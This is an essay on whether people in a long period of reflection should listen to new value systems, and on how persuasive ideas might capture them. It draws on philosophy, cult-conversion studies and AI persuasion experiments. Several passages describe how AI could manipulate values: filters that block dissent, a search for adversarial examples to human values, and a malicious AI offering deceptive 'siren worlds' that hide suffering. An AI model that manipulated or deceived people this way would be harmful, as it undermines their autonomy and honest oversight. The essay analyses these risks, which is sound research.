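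The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objects that amateurs' sense of what is obvious is unreliable, because they have not trained it on a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl replies that this sense is sometimes good enough for knowledge, and that amateurs may have other strong support for their beliefs, as most people do for the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun. But moral beliefs seldom have such support. Many people once found it obvious that slavery was acceptable, and they could have used Fantl's defence just as well.

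Fantl grants that people who wrongly think they know something will misuse his principle. He compares it to the rule that it is safe to shoot an empty gun. Someone who wrongly believes a gun is empty may kill a person by following this rule, but the rule is still true. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help much with moral reflection, because people reflect on their values partly to find out which of them they can claim to know, and Fantl offers no general method for that.

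A person can also study an argument with no intention of letting it move her. Fantl imagines someone who spends his life studying Zeno's arguments and never worries that they might be sound. People could perhaps examine a suspicious value system this way without considering it in Neyman's sense, as long as their resolve held. Fantl is more pessimistic about closed-minded conversations with people who sincerely hold a view. He thinks they easily become manipulative, or else condescending and ineffective. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that closed-minded engagement can be fruitful. Either way, it can't do everything the duty to listen is supposed to do, because a person who has already decided not to change her mind will not correct her values.

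Battaly thinks closed-mindedness is a vice in ordinary surroundings but can be a virtue in sufficiently bad ones. She imagines a knowledgeable person waking up in Orwell's Oceania, where falsehoods are everywhere. Battaly suggests that some of these falsehoods have become relevant options just because they are so widespread, so this person would be closed-minded if she ignored them. But if she took them seriously, she would waste a great deal of effort and might come to believe what the Ministry of Truth wants her to. By ignoring them, she keeps her true beliefs and can continue her own inquiries.

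Philosophers disagree about whether someone still knows a thing after dismissing evidence against it that she can't answer. Battaly accepts that the person may be left with true beliefs that no longer count as knowledge, but thinks the alternative would be worse.

This argument applies to values more naturally than Orwell's example suggests. Battaly counts norms that discredit women and people of colour as part of a hostile environment, and she thinks members of these groups may already live in one. Closed-mindedness could help them avoid becoming servile. For example, a woman might refuse to take seriously a doctrine that ranks her below men, and few people would tell her that she has a duty to consider it.

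But people can misjudge how hostile their surroundings are. A sect might teach its members that everyone outside is lying to them, and the members would then think they were living in the Oceania of *1984*. Battaly's argument excludes this case only because she assumes that the person already has knowledge. She also limits the argument to extreme conditions, and in 2018 she judged that her own society was still several magnitudes away from *1984*.

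Kripke's, Fantl's and Battaly's arguments all assume a person who knows the answer to a particular question. People plausibly know that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but they don't know how to weigh future people against present ones, or what makes a life go best. New value systems would probably differ from their own mostly on these harder questions. The three arguments might therefore excuse people from reopening some moral questions while leaving them a great deal to listen to.

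### Anscombe's refusal to argue

Elizabeth Anscombe defended a more drastic refusal in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), her attack on the moral philosophy of her time. If someone thinks, in advance, that it is open to question whether the judicial execution of innocent people should be completely ruled out, she writes, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind" (included in the University of Notre Dame's *Elizabeth Anscombe*, a selection from her writings). She exempts a person who has this thought in a concrete situation, whom she calls a normally tempted human being.

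Anscombe's reasoning, which she doesn't set out in steps, might be as follows. A just person rules out certain acts, whatever good they might do. Someone who asks whether the benefits could justify such an act has already stopped ruling it out. Debating the question with him would require the just person to treat it as open too, so she declines.

Brad Hooker, a moral philosopher, accused Anscombe of begging the question. *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* (2004) replies in her defence that she was plainly declining to argue, so she can't have been arguing badly. Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* offers a more substantial defence. On this reading, someone who doubts that it is murder to kill the innocent no longer grasps the concept of murder, rather than holding a false belief that evidence could correct. Criticizing his premises won't restore that grasp, and it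 would be better to draw his attention to what he has overlooked. Anscombe did this herself when she wrote against defenders of President Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so she did engage with views she thought corrupt, though rarely on their own terms.

Unlike Kripke's puzzle, Anscombe's refusal applies specifically to morals. Mill gives the most serious reply to it. He warned that people make their most dreadful mistakes when they consider an opinion too immoral to hear. One of his examples is Socrates, whom an Athenian court condemned to death for impiety and for corrupting the young. Mill believed that the judges honestly thought him guilty. Someone who feels sure that only a corrupt mind could raise a question may likewise be repeating the prejudices of her time.

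Anscombe can answer part of this. She doesn't stop anyone else from hearing the other side, so she isn't assuming infallibility in Mill's sense. She also treats only one narrow question about what people may do as settled. A person could agree with her about executing the innocent and still consider new views on animals, pleasure or the size of future populations.

*Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* raises the possibility that steadfastness and imaginative breadth are both virtues but aren't fully compatible. If so, one person may find it hard to have both, and a society might do better to have some people of each kind. Battaly notes that several philosophers think a group can gain knowledge even when some or all of its members are closed-minded.

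### Reflection that cannot change the starting point

Even if people have good reason to listen, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that most will want to. They imagine Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch, which would show that she wanted to do what was best. Or she might keep helping the poor because that was what she had cared about all along. In that case a new moral argument, however good, would give her little reason to change.

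Some people might therefore accept only constrained reflection, which takes certain beliefs for granted and can't end by rejecting them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the examples of environmentalism, a particular religion, and an overwhelming concern for biological humans. They compare this to how a politician usually picks advisers who share her worldview and asks them how to put it into practice, not whether it is fundamentally wrong. With advanced AI, each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, some millions of years long. But someone who had fixed the conclusions in advance would learn only how to pursue them more effectively.

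Others might not want to follow the results of any moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person about to buy a birthday present for their partner. This person suspects that after countless years of earnest thought they would spend the money differently, perhaps because they could no longer justify caring more about their partner than about a stranger. Most people would presumably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people today mostly find the idea of such reflection confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their more reflective self as an alien creature they would not want to become.

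Moorhouse and MacAskill think the reflective self would often be unable to explain its reasons, because an argument that persuades someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. They compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Someone who already had a strong wish to defer to their reflective self might accept its advice without understanding it, but few people seem to have that wish.

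All this is Moorhouse and MacAskill's impression, not a survey result, and people might become more interested in reflection once they saw it settle real disputes. Constraining reflection is also not always a failure. The person with the birthday present may know that their partner deserves special care, and Fantl would then advise them to disregard clever arguments to the contrary. Whether a constraint is acceptable depends on how much it excludes. A rule against murder leaves nearly all moral questions open, but people who assumed that biological humans always come first would settle how to treat artificial minds before anyone had looked into it.

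Social pressure can also close reflection to dissenting views, even when people are privately willing to listen. Mill thought that in Victorian England stigma suppressed dissent more effectively than the law did. People who depended on others for their income risked losing it if they expressed unpopular opinions, so heresies stayed within small circles, neither spreading nor dying out. He believed the greatest harm fell on people who weren't heretics, because the fear of heresy kept them from following their own thoughts to the end.

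Outside pressure has also sometimes forced closed communities to change. In the nineteenth century, the US government pressed the Mormon Church hard to end polygamy, one of its defining practices. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the case to show how incentives shape what people believe, so it is not a model of moral inquiry. But it suggests that even a community with firm doctrines found it hard to shield its members' values from the outside world.

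### The advantage of being certain

AI could make such shielding much easier. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, describes a world in which people use powerful AI systems to change one another's values. Some of these people are sure that their values are simple, such as making the universe as complex as possible or glorifying their god. They see no need for further moral development, so they can tell their AI to block every message that might change their minds. People who are unsure of their values can't do this without giving up the chance to improve them.

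People who are unsure of their values need an AI that lets in useful arguments and keeps out manipulation. Dai thinks this is much harder to build than an AI that manipulates. Developers can test a manipulative AI by checking whether its target has accepted the intended values, but no comparably simple test distinguishes manipulation from honest discussion. People with simple values would therefore have an advantage both in protecting their own values and in changing other people's.

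Such a filter would also make Kripke's resolution much easier to keep. Harman replied to the paradox that a person who receives strong contrary evidence may lose the right to ignore it, but with a good enough filter she would never receive it. She could set the filter while she was certain and might never again meet anything that made her doubt that decision.

Over a long period, this could end a society's reflection without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the people who are still listening close themselves off each decade and nobody opens up again. Fewer than half will be listening after 690 years, and only about 4 in 100,000 after 10,000 years. If instead 0.1% of the closed people open up each decade, the share who listen eventually settles at about 9%. New generations might start out more open than this suggests, unless parents also set their children's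 filters. Neyman's goal of informing a majority would then depend on how many people had considered a good value system before they stopped listening.

Dai's asymmetry may be smaller in practice because moral arguments often come mixed with ordinary facts. Someone who blocks everything that might change her values could also miss information she needs for trade, medicine or defence. Another objection is that an AI loyal to an uncertain person would foresee the danger to her values and protect her from it. Dai replies that many people may not worry about their values being corrupted, and that under some designs their AI would give this danger no more weight than they do. Even a well-meaning AI might corrupt someone's values by accident if technology advanced faster than moral understanding.

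If people close themselves off mainly because they fear manipulation by rivals, keeping deliberation separate from competition between groups might help. It would help less with people who close themselves off because they are certain, since they think they have nothing left to learn.

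## How considering a value system could fix someone's values for good

People who stop considering new values keep the mistakes they already have, but considering new values risks capture by bad ones. To be captured, a person has to consider a bad value system, come to accept it, and then never give it up.

Neyman's definition of a viral value system requires both acceptance and permanence. Let *a* be the chance that someone who considers a system accepts it, and *k* the chance that someone who accepts it keeps it for good. The system is viral only if *a* × *k* is more than one half, so *a* and *k* must each be more than one half. A doctrine that 90% of listeners accept is not viral if half of those who accept it later drop it, because only 45% of listeners keep it.

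The longer people live, the harder it is for a doctrine to fix their values for good. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of a doctrine's adherents leave each year and nobody returns. After 60 years, 55% still believe, so the doctrine could keep most people until they die. If people lived for a thousand years, almost nobody would still believe at the end. To keep half of them that long, the doctrine would have to lose less than 0.07% a year. Capturing people who live indefinitely therefore probably requires something that stops them from leaving, as well as persuasiveness.

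### Human values outside familiar conditions

The duty to listen explains why people would be exposed to traps, but why they would accept one is less obvious. Wei Dai suggests an answer by comparing people with machine-learning systems, which learn a task from examples and often fail on inputs unlike those examples.

People cause some of these failures deliberately, using adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err. *ironing out the squiggles*, an essay on LessWrong, explains how to make one for a program that recognises pictures. When developers train the program, they calculate how to adjust each of its internal settings to improve its answers. An attacker can do much the same calculation for the picture, to find how to adjust each pixel to make the answer worse. The adjustments can be too small for a person to notice and still make the program confidently give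 a nonsensical answer.

Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of such problems, since people formed their moral reactions in a narrow range of circumstances. He gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Most people have no trained intuition about whether the player may shut the game down, or whether it matters if she saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures live on in other copies. Always leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

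Dai used to think that people had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison made him more pessimistic. He now suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly outside it.

Dai's well-meaning AI could push people out of this region by advancing technology too quickly. It could also offer them pleasures that part of their motivation can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games. If they asked it for moral arguments, it might produce wrong but extremely persuasive ones that could lead them into a trap. By trying to learn what people like most, the AI could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values.

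One commenter objected that a person's values can't be wrong in this way, since they are the standard. Dai replied that answers outside the familiar region may be close to random, and that it seems odd to treat random answers as what someone really values. His comparison requires only that people's judgments become unreliable, and it leaves open whether captured values count as mistaken.

### Whether careful reasoning would catch the error

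Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was weaker than it looks. He agreed that people's quick judgments of value would go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But people can also reason explicitly and recognise the limits of their knowledge, so they should often be able to notice that something is wrong. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on.

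Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. He gave several reasons why this might not be enough:

- Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards a conclusion they already want.
- One can be so confident that it overrides the other.
- People who notice that they are confused about their values may still not know what it would be safe to do.

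He thought the check might protect people from one another much of the time, though he suggested it might have failed with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults. He doubted it would hold up against a far more powerful search for whatever could get past it.

A bad idea is more likely to get past a person's checks if someone has searched for one that will. Suppose, for illustration, that intuition and reasoning each independently fail to reject one bad idea in ten. A person who meets a single bad idea then has a 1% chance of accepting it. But a persuader who can test a thousand bad ideas on a good model of that person will find about ten that pass both checks, and can present one of those. Checks that protect her well against ideas she meets by chance therefore hardly protect her against ideas selected to pass them, even though the checks are just as accurate in both cases.

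The checks may not be independent either. As *ironing out the squiggles* notes, an adversarial example made for one image classifier often fools others. Shah had heard from other researchers that, for this reason, combining several classifiers mostly doesn't help. Intuition and reasoning differ more than two similar classifiers do, but they belong to the same person, with the same wishes and upbringing.

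People also disagree about whether to trust reflection or instinct when they conflict. A commenter called cousin_it argued that instinct is a safety check on reflection, which is the dangerous part. For example, someone's grand theory of society might imply that a class of people must die to bring about a golden age, while he feels that killing so many people is wrong. Instinct is a good guide here, but it offers little help in Dai's example of the computer game. Dai came to think of reflection and instinct as checks on each other, which seems right but incomplete.

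Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems try to do what their users want, agreed that some inputs lead people to behave badly by standards they would endorse on reflection. But he asked what the comparison to security flaws in machine learning adds to that claim, because the problem in humans and its available solutions differ in their details from those in machine learning.

The main remedy for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for altered pictures that fool the program, label them correctly, and train the program on them. In a comment on *ironing out the squiggles*, Dai observed that this requires correct labels and an account of what the attacker is allowed to do. Developers can assume that a picture of a bird still shows a bird after a tiny change to its pixels, but nobody has a comparable list of correct answers about what is valuable.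 If people supplied the labels, their own values might already contain adversarial examples. Developers can also fool a program a million times and keep the improved version, whereas a person may not recover from the first value system that fools her.

Christiano suggests other kinds of work, such as learning which pressures corrupt people's values, changing institutions to reduce those pressures, and building AI systems that better help people clarify what they want. His objection is therefore mostly about how to address the problem, and it gives little reason to think that people are less vulnerable than Dai fears.

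### Evidence from vision

Experiments have tested a much simpler version of Dai's idea, that adversarial examples exist for human sight. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes the "crocodile conjecture" that they don't. According to the paper, the question is hard to settle because the usual methods of searching for such examples don't work on people. People's responses vary over time and depend on what they have just seen, and nobody can calculate how a brain's answer would change with each pixel.

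According to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, altered pictures sway both people and machines, but machines far more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, report a much larger effect on people. They altered pictures by up to 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. They then showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

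When the researchers used an ordinary image classifier to design the changes, people hardly noticed. With an adversarially trained classifier, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. The researchers could also steer people toward an animal picked in advance, which people chose 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

The researchers attacked a computer model that resembled human vision closely enough for the attack to work on people too, so they didn't need access to anyone's brain. Something similar might be possible with ideas. In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, Neyman expects that a superintelligent AI could search for viral ideas by simulating people's reactions to them. He points out that humanity has explored only a tiny part of the space of possible ideas, so it would be surprising if the most viral ideas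 so far were close to the most viral ones possible. He also expects people's defences to improve, and says it is unclear whether attack or defence would improve more.

Seeing a picture is still very different from considering a value system. The participants had a fraction of a second to look and couldn't discuss what they saw, and a wrong answer about one picture didn't stop them from seeing the next one correctly. At most, the results make it more plausible that acceptance can go wrong in ways people don't expect.

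The participants may not even have made mistakes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines an adversarial example by the mistake it causes, and assumes that a small change to a picture doesn't change the true answer. But if a few well-chosen changes make a picture of a dog really look like a cat, someone who answers "cat" may be describing it accurately. With pictures, researchers can at least check the original photograph.

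### Why the most appealing idea may not be the best

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, describes how people could choose something terrible even while examining it as carefully as they can. He imagines a malicious superintelligent AI that can only design possible futures and show them to people. If they approve of one, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI's best plan is to offer a "siren world", which seems irresistibly attractive but hides enormous suffering.

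Armstrong imagines a siren world that at first looks strange and a little frightening, with a hint of something worth understanding. As he studies it, he seems to discover what he has always valued but could never put into words. It prompts new thoughts about goodness, then confirms them. Whenever he has a doubt, he finds an answer that makes him admire the world more. He could study it for years and feel wiser the whole time. The AI succeeds because a whole future is far more complicated than any set of tests people could apply to it, so the AI can put the suffering where they won't look.

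If a world like this is possible, people could come across it without a malicious AI, by searching through every possible future for the one that impressed them most.

One objection is that being happy is easier than faking happiness. A siren world needs both its horrors and the means to conceal them, so good worlds that pass the tests should be more common. Armstrong grants that this may be true of siren worlds, but he thinks the search would also find "marketing worlds", which hide nothing especially evil and put all their resources into making a good impression. People in a truly happy world don't spend their time proving their happiness to an imaginary observer, so puppets who can display any feeling on demand would probably score higher than free and happy people on any test of apparent happiness.

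This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Extra tests don't solve the problem, because the chosen future will then be whichever does best on all of them together. Armstrong recommends searching less hard. People could accept the first future that seems good enough, or choose only among the outcomes of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million futures. He thinks a marketing world is unlikely among so few, as long as none of the decisions involves turning on an AI that itself aims to impress people. But searching less also makes it harder to find something excellent, so he faces much the same conflict as Neyman. One commenter objected that lowering the standard doesn't by itself make a world better in the respects the tests leave out, so someone has to aim at those too.

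Armstrong writes about possible futures, but his reasoning also applies to value systems. People in a long reflection would tend to hear the most appealing ideas even if they didn't look for them, because the ideas that attract the most followers have the most people promoting them. Rival groups would also have reason to make their own ideas even more appealing.

### Value systems that close the way out

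A bad value system, however appealing, captures someone only if she never changes her mind afterwards. Neyman's simplest explanation of how this could happen is that the value system includes an instruction not to consider any others. Anyone who fully adopts it will then never consider another.

He adds that this doesn't work today, because people don't follow their values perfectly. A believer may think she should avoid outside ideas but still read a book a friend lent her. A single lapse may change her mind, and she will have many chances to lapse over a lifetime.

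Neyman thinks "sophisticated mind control technology" would make such systems much more dangerous, though he doesn't describe it. An AI filter like the one Dai describes might be enough to do this. At present a believer has to obey the instruction every day, but if she installed a filter she couldn't remove, she would have to obey it only once. Believers who know they are weak-willed are the most likely to drift away today, and they would have the strongest reason to install such a filter.

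If she can switch the filter off, she can still abandon the doctrine, and her chance of holding it for a thousand years may remain small. Others might also persuade or force her to remove the filter. Technology would therefore make a persuasive doctrine permanent mainly where it lets people make choices they can't later undo.

A value system can also keep people committed to it without an explicit ban. For example, it might lead them to see doubt as a moral weakness, or to judge every alternative by standards they learned from the system. They could then examine many rival views and reject each one.

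Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, add that the potent ideas they warn of might also discourage further change and so trap the people who adopt them. They compare such ideas to "epistemic black holes", but don't give an example or estimate how likely they are.

Neyman's definition of a trap leaves out false views about non-moral matters. Someone with excellent values could still do great harm if she became permanently convinced that animals feel no pain, or that a disaster will follow unless everyone obeys a certain leader. Screening only value systems would miss such beliefs. Moorhouse and MacAskill list them among the things that could prevent a very good future even if people would otherwise have come to agree on what is good.

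### Whether persuasive value systems tend to be good

This would matter little if nearly all viral value systems were good, because most people who were captured would then hold correct values. Neyman expects only a weak positive correlation between virality and goodness, and thinks it may be negative among the most viral systems. He offers little evidence beyond his judgment that the most viral ideas in history have "an okay but not great track record", and argues that anyone who thinks viral systems are nearly always good should explain why.

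The best explanation is that true things are generally easier to argue for, as Neyman himself concedes. Someone defending a true claim can invite others to check each step without having to hope they miss a flaw. If this holds for values, the best value systems should have an advantage that grows as people become better informed and have more time to think.

This advantage might have to be very strong to make the most appealing value system likely to be good. Suppose, for illustration, that appeal and worth each follow a bell curve across value systems, that only the best 1% of systems count as good, and that someone picks the most appealing of a thousand. If the correlation between appeal and worth is 0.3, the chosen system has about an 8% chance of being good, which is eight times the chance from picking at random. Even with a correlation of 0.7, the chance is just under one half. Both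 sides can therefore be partly right, because truth may help an idea spread even if most of the ideas that spread furthest are not good.

A value system can fall short of the ideal without being a trap, however. Neyman calls a system bad only if it is at most 1% as good as the ideal, and many appealing but mistaken systems might be much better than that. A weak correlation is therefore stronger evidence that many viral systems aren't good than that many are traps.

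The advantage of truth is also less certain for values than for ordinary facts, because it requires that there be something for the arguments to get right. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that much stronger arguments for the correct moral view are one thing that could lead very different beings, even aliens and AIs, to the same values. But they also expect that view to seem strange to most people, and if it does, even an excellent argument for it might persuade hardly anyone. On idealizing subjectivism, different value systems might have the advantage with different listeners.

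The correlation between a value system's appeal and its worth probably also depends on where the ideas come from. When people propose value systems because they sincerely believe them, and listeners have time to find the flaws, a system's success may be good evidence of its worth. An AI that tests millions of variations for their effect on listeners can make a bad system more appealing without making it any better. It could do the same for a good system, so listeners would learn very little about either system's worth from its appeal.

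## How strongly ideas have captured people so far

An idea is viral if a person who considers it has a better than even chance of adopting it for good. Studies of religious conversion and experiments on persuasion show how close real ideas have come to this. They don't measure virality directly, because researchers seldom know how many people seriously considered a doctrine, and nobody can follow converts forever. But even a short study can show that a doctrine wasn't viral for most of the people who heard it at length, if few of them adopted it or most of those who did soon abandoned it.

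### The Unification Church workshops

The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church, a new religion. Its members, popularly known as Moonies, believed he was the Messiah. In the 1970s some gave up promising careers to sell flowers on the street and were willing to marry people they had never met. Many outsiders could explain this only as brainwashing.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the British members for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% of them did not join, and most who did left within two years by their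 own choice. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) puts the share who were still full-time members after two years at 4%.

Neyman defines virality separately for each person, so the doctrine could have been viral for a few of the people who came, even though their average chance of staying was 4%. But it was viral for fewer than 8% of them, even if everyone who stayed for two years then stayed for life, because 8% with an even chance of staying would have accounted for the whole 4%.

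This probably overstates how well the doctrine could persuade people by itself. People who agree to spend days with a religious group are likely to be more receptive than the general public, and the workshops offered far more than arguments. According to The Spectator, recruiters never left guests alone and gave them a lot of flattering attention. But a count of full-time members misses people who left the church and kept its beliefs.

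An American study from the same period had similar results. Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) followed 104 potential converts through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% (about nine people) eventually joined, which was fewer than a third of those who chose to continue. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late, so the recruits' circumstances seem to have mattered as well as the teaching.

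Barker has since found that a large majority of the first cohort of second-generation members left too. They had far longer to absorb the doctrine than anyone at a workshop, and many of their friends and relatives presumably believed it.

Four percent is still a high yield from one workshop, considering how much full-time members gave up, but it is less than a tenth of what viral spread would require.

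### The dispute over brainwashing

In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them in a mass suicide that the community had rehearsed. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes how the public then became much more willing to believe that new religions control their members' minds. Some parents hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult converts and held them until they renounced their faith. The academics who supported the brainwashing theory were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it.

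The psychologist Margaret Singer was one supporter of brainwashing theories. In *The process of brainwashing*, she cites Cardinal Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary and a man of great personal strength, who falsely confessed to crimes and falsely accused his colleagues under pressure from his captors. Two critics, Anthony and Robbins, object to a model of conversion that treats psychological pressure as fully equivalent to physical captivity. Introvigne (2022), in *Brainwashing*, writes that most academics and courts have long rejected brainwashing theories, although his research centre, CESNUR, is a party to the dispute.

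Each side has reason to distrust the other's evidence. Barker points out that supporters of the theory rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. People who left voluntarily gave much less hostile accounts. Barker's opponents called her an apologist for cults. She had attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, but she secured independent funding for her research and insisted on a full membership list so that the church couldn't choose whom she interviewed.

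Part of the disagreement is about what "brainwashing" means. It can mean recruitment that hardly anyone can resist, or practices inside a group that make it very hard for members to leave. Barker's figures are strong evidence against irresistible recruitment, but a group could still have a powerful hold on the few who join. Most people who joined the Unification Church also left within two years, though other groups may have kept their members longer.

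The most frightening cases involved coercion or isolation as well as ideas. Mindszenty was a prisoner, and a false confession doesn't show that he had adopted his captors' values. Jonestown was in the jungle, and several of the dead had been shot while trying to escape. A trap in Neyman's sense works on people who merely consider it, so it needs no guards. These cases are better evidence of how long a group can keep people once they can't leave than of how such traps work. That matters for the long reflection if technology such as Dai's AI filter could isolate believers without a remote location or a prison.

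### How Christianity grew

A doctrine can spread very widely without being viral. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that the number of Christians grew by about 40% a decade from the year 40 to the year 300. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Stark's *The Rise of Christianity*, he assumed 1,000 Christians at the start and about 6 million at the end, roughly a tenth of the Roman Empire's population, and calculated the steady growth rate this implied. The Mormon church grew about as fast between 1880 and 1980.

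Growth of 40% a decade is about 3.4% a year, so the average believer added one Christian every 29 years. In *The Rate of Christian Growth*, on The Ehrman Blog, the historian Bart Ehrman writes that every ten Christians had to win over only four more people in ten years. He also suggests starting from about 20 followers soon after Jesus's death. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, on the same blog, this raises the required growth to 56% a decade up to the year 312. Even at that rate, the average believer would have added one Christian about every 22 years.

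We can't tell from these rates how persuasive Christianity was, because nobody knows how many people considered it and rejected it. Suppose that for every believer, one outsider a year gave the faith serious thought. If births, deaths and departures cancelled out, about 3.4% of those outsiders must have converted. If most serious listeners had converted instead, each believer would have found one at most about once every fifteen years, which seems far too rare for a religion with missionaries.

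However, births, deaths and departures may not have cancelled out. Converts had to replace Christians who died or gave up the faith, so there must have been more conversions than the net growth suggests. But believers' children also added to the total without anyone having to persuade an adult. Social networks complicate the estimate further. Turchin, who has tested Stark's model mathematically, notes that it assumes that people convert other people. Someone who joined because her brother and closest friends had may have cared more about them than about the doctrine.

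Political power explains little of the growth that Stark estimated, since the period he covered ends before the emperor Constantine converted in 312. It mattered a great deal later, because an emperor's favour gave people reasons to become Christian that were unrelated to the strength of the case for Christianity.

A movement that grows slowly can still become very large during a long reflection. A movement of 1,000 people growing 40% a decade would reach 8 billion in about 470 years if it never ran short of new listeners. A bad value system could therefore take over a society even if most people who considered it rejected it, as long as it kept its converts and they kept recruiting. Such a system would not be a trap in Neyman's sense.

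### Mercier's case that people are hard to persuade

The workshop results fit the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most writers on propaganda suppose. If speakers could easily mislead their listeners, he reasons, the listeners would have done better to stop listening, and human communication would have broken down. People must therefore have evolved ways of checking what others tell them, which Mercier calls "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means well. He thinks that people who are too tired or distracted to make these checks usually reject the message.

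On this account, propaganda and political campaigns mostly fail unless they tell people what they were already inclined to think. Part of Mercier's explanation for why so many people nonetheless hold false beliefs is that these beliefs often do them little harm. For example, a man may repeat a rumour that a restaurant hides kidnapped children without doing what someone who really believed it would do, such as trying to free them.

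Mercier's argument fits the workshop figures well, but it is less reassuring about the future. Its evolutionary part concerns the kinds of persuaders that people's ancestors faced, and they never faced an AI that can test thousands of messages on a model of its listener. Beliefs that people rarely act on may also start to have consequences. Someone who holds an absurd doctrine today mostly lacks the means to act on it, but if she had powerful AI to carry out her wishes, she might only have to say what she wanted.

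### Conversations with persuasive AI

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

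In these experiments, giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, even though fears about AI persuasion often centre on messages that exploit a particular person's weaknesses. Telling the model to fill its messages with facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

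*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves, were paid to research them in advance, and could win up to £1,000.

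AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average and the debaters by 8.3. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did no better than the debaters. Among participants who had opposed the position before the conversation, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

That 48%, which looks very close to Neyman's threshold, describes opinions about one policy immediately after the conversation, and few of these changes seem to have lasted. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the same positions again. Among them, the average effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If the former opponents drifted back at the average rate, only about 7% of them would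 still have been supporters.

The researchers found the same pattern with donations. They offered participants a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for that charity for years, raised it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

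Neither the workshops nor the AI conversations achieved virality. The workshops fell short at recruitment, as the Unification Church won over only about 10% of its guests, though it kept roughly two in five of those for two years. The AI conversations fell short at retention. AI won over almost half of its opponents within 15 minutes, but most of the effect had gone within a year. One likely reason is that the participants went back to their usual friends and news, which would have pulled them towards their old opinions, whereas people who joined the church moved into a community of believers.

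### Whether truth helped

Mercier's account of open vigilance and Neyman's concession that true claims are generally easier to argue for both suggest that persuaders should do better when arguing for something true. The two sets of AI experiments offer only limited support for this.

AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods, as how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost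 unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

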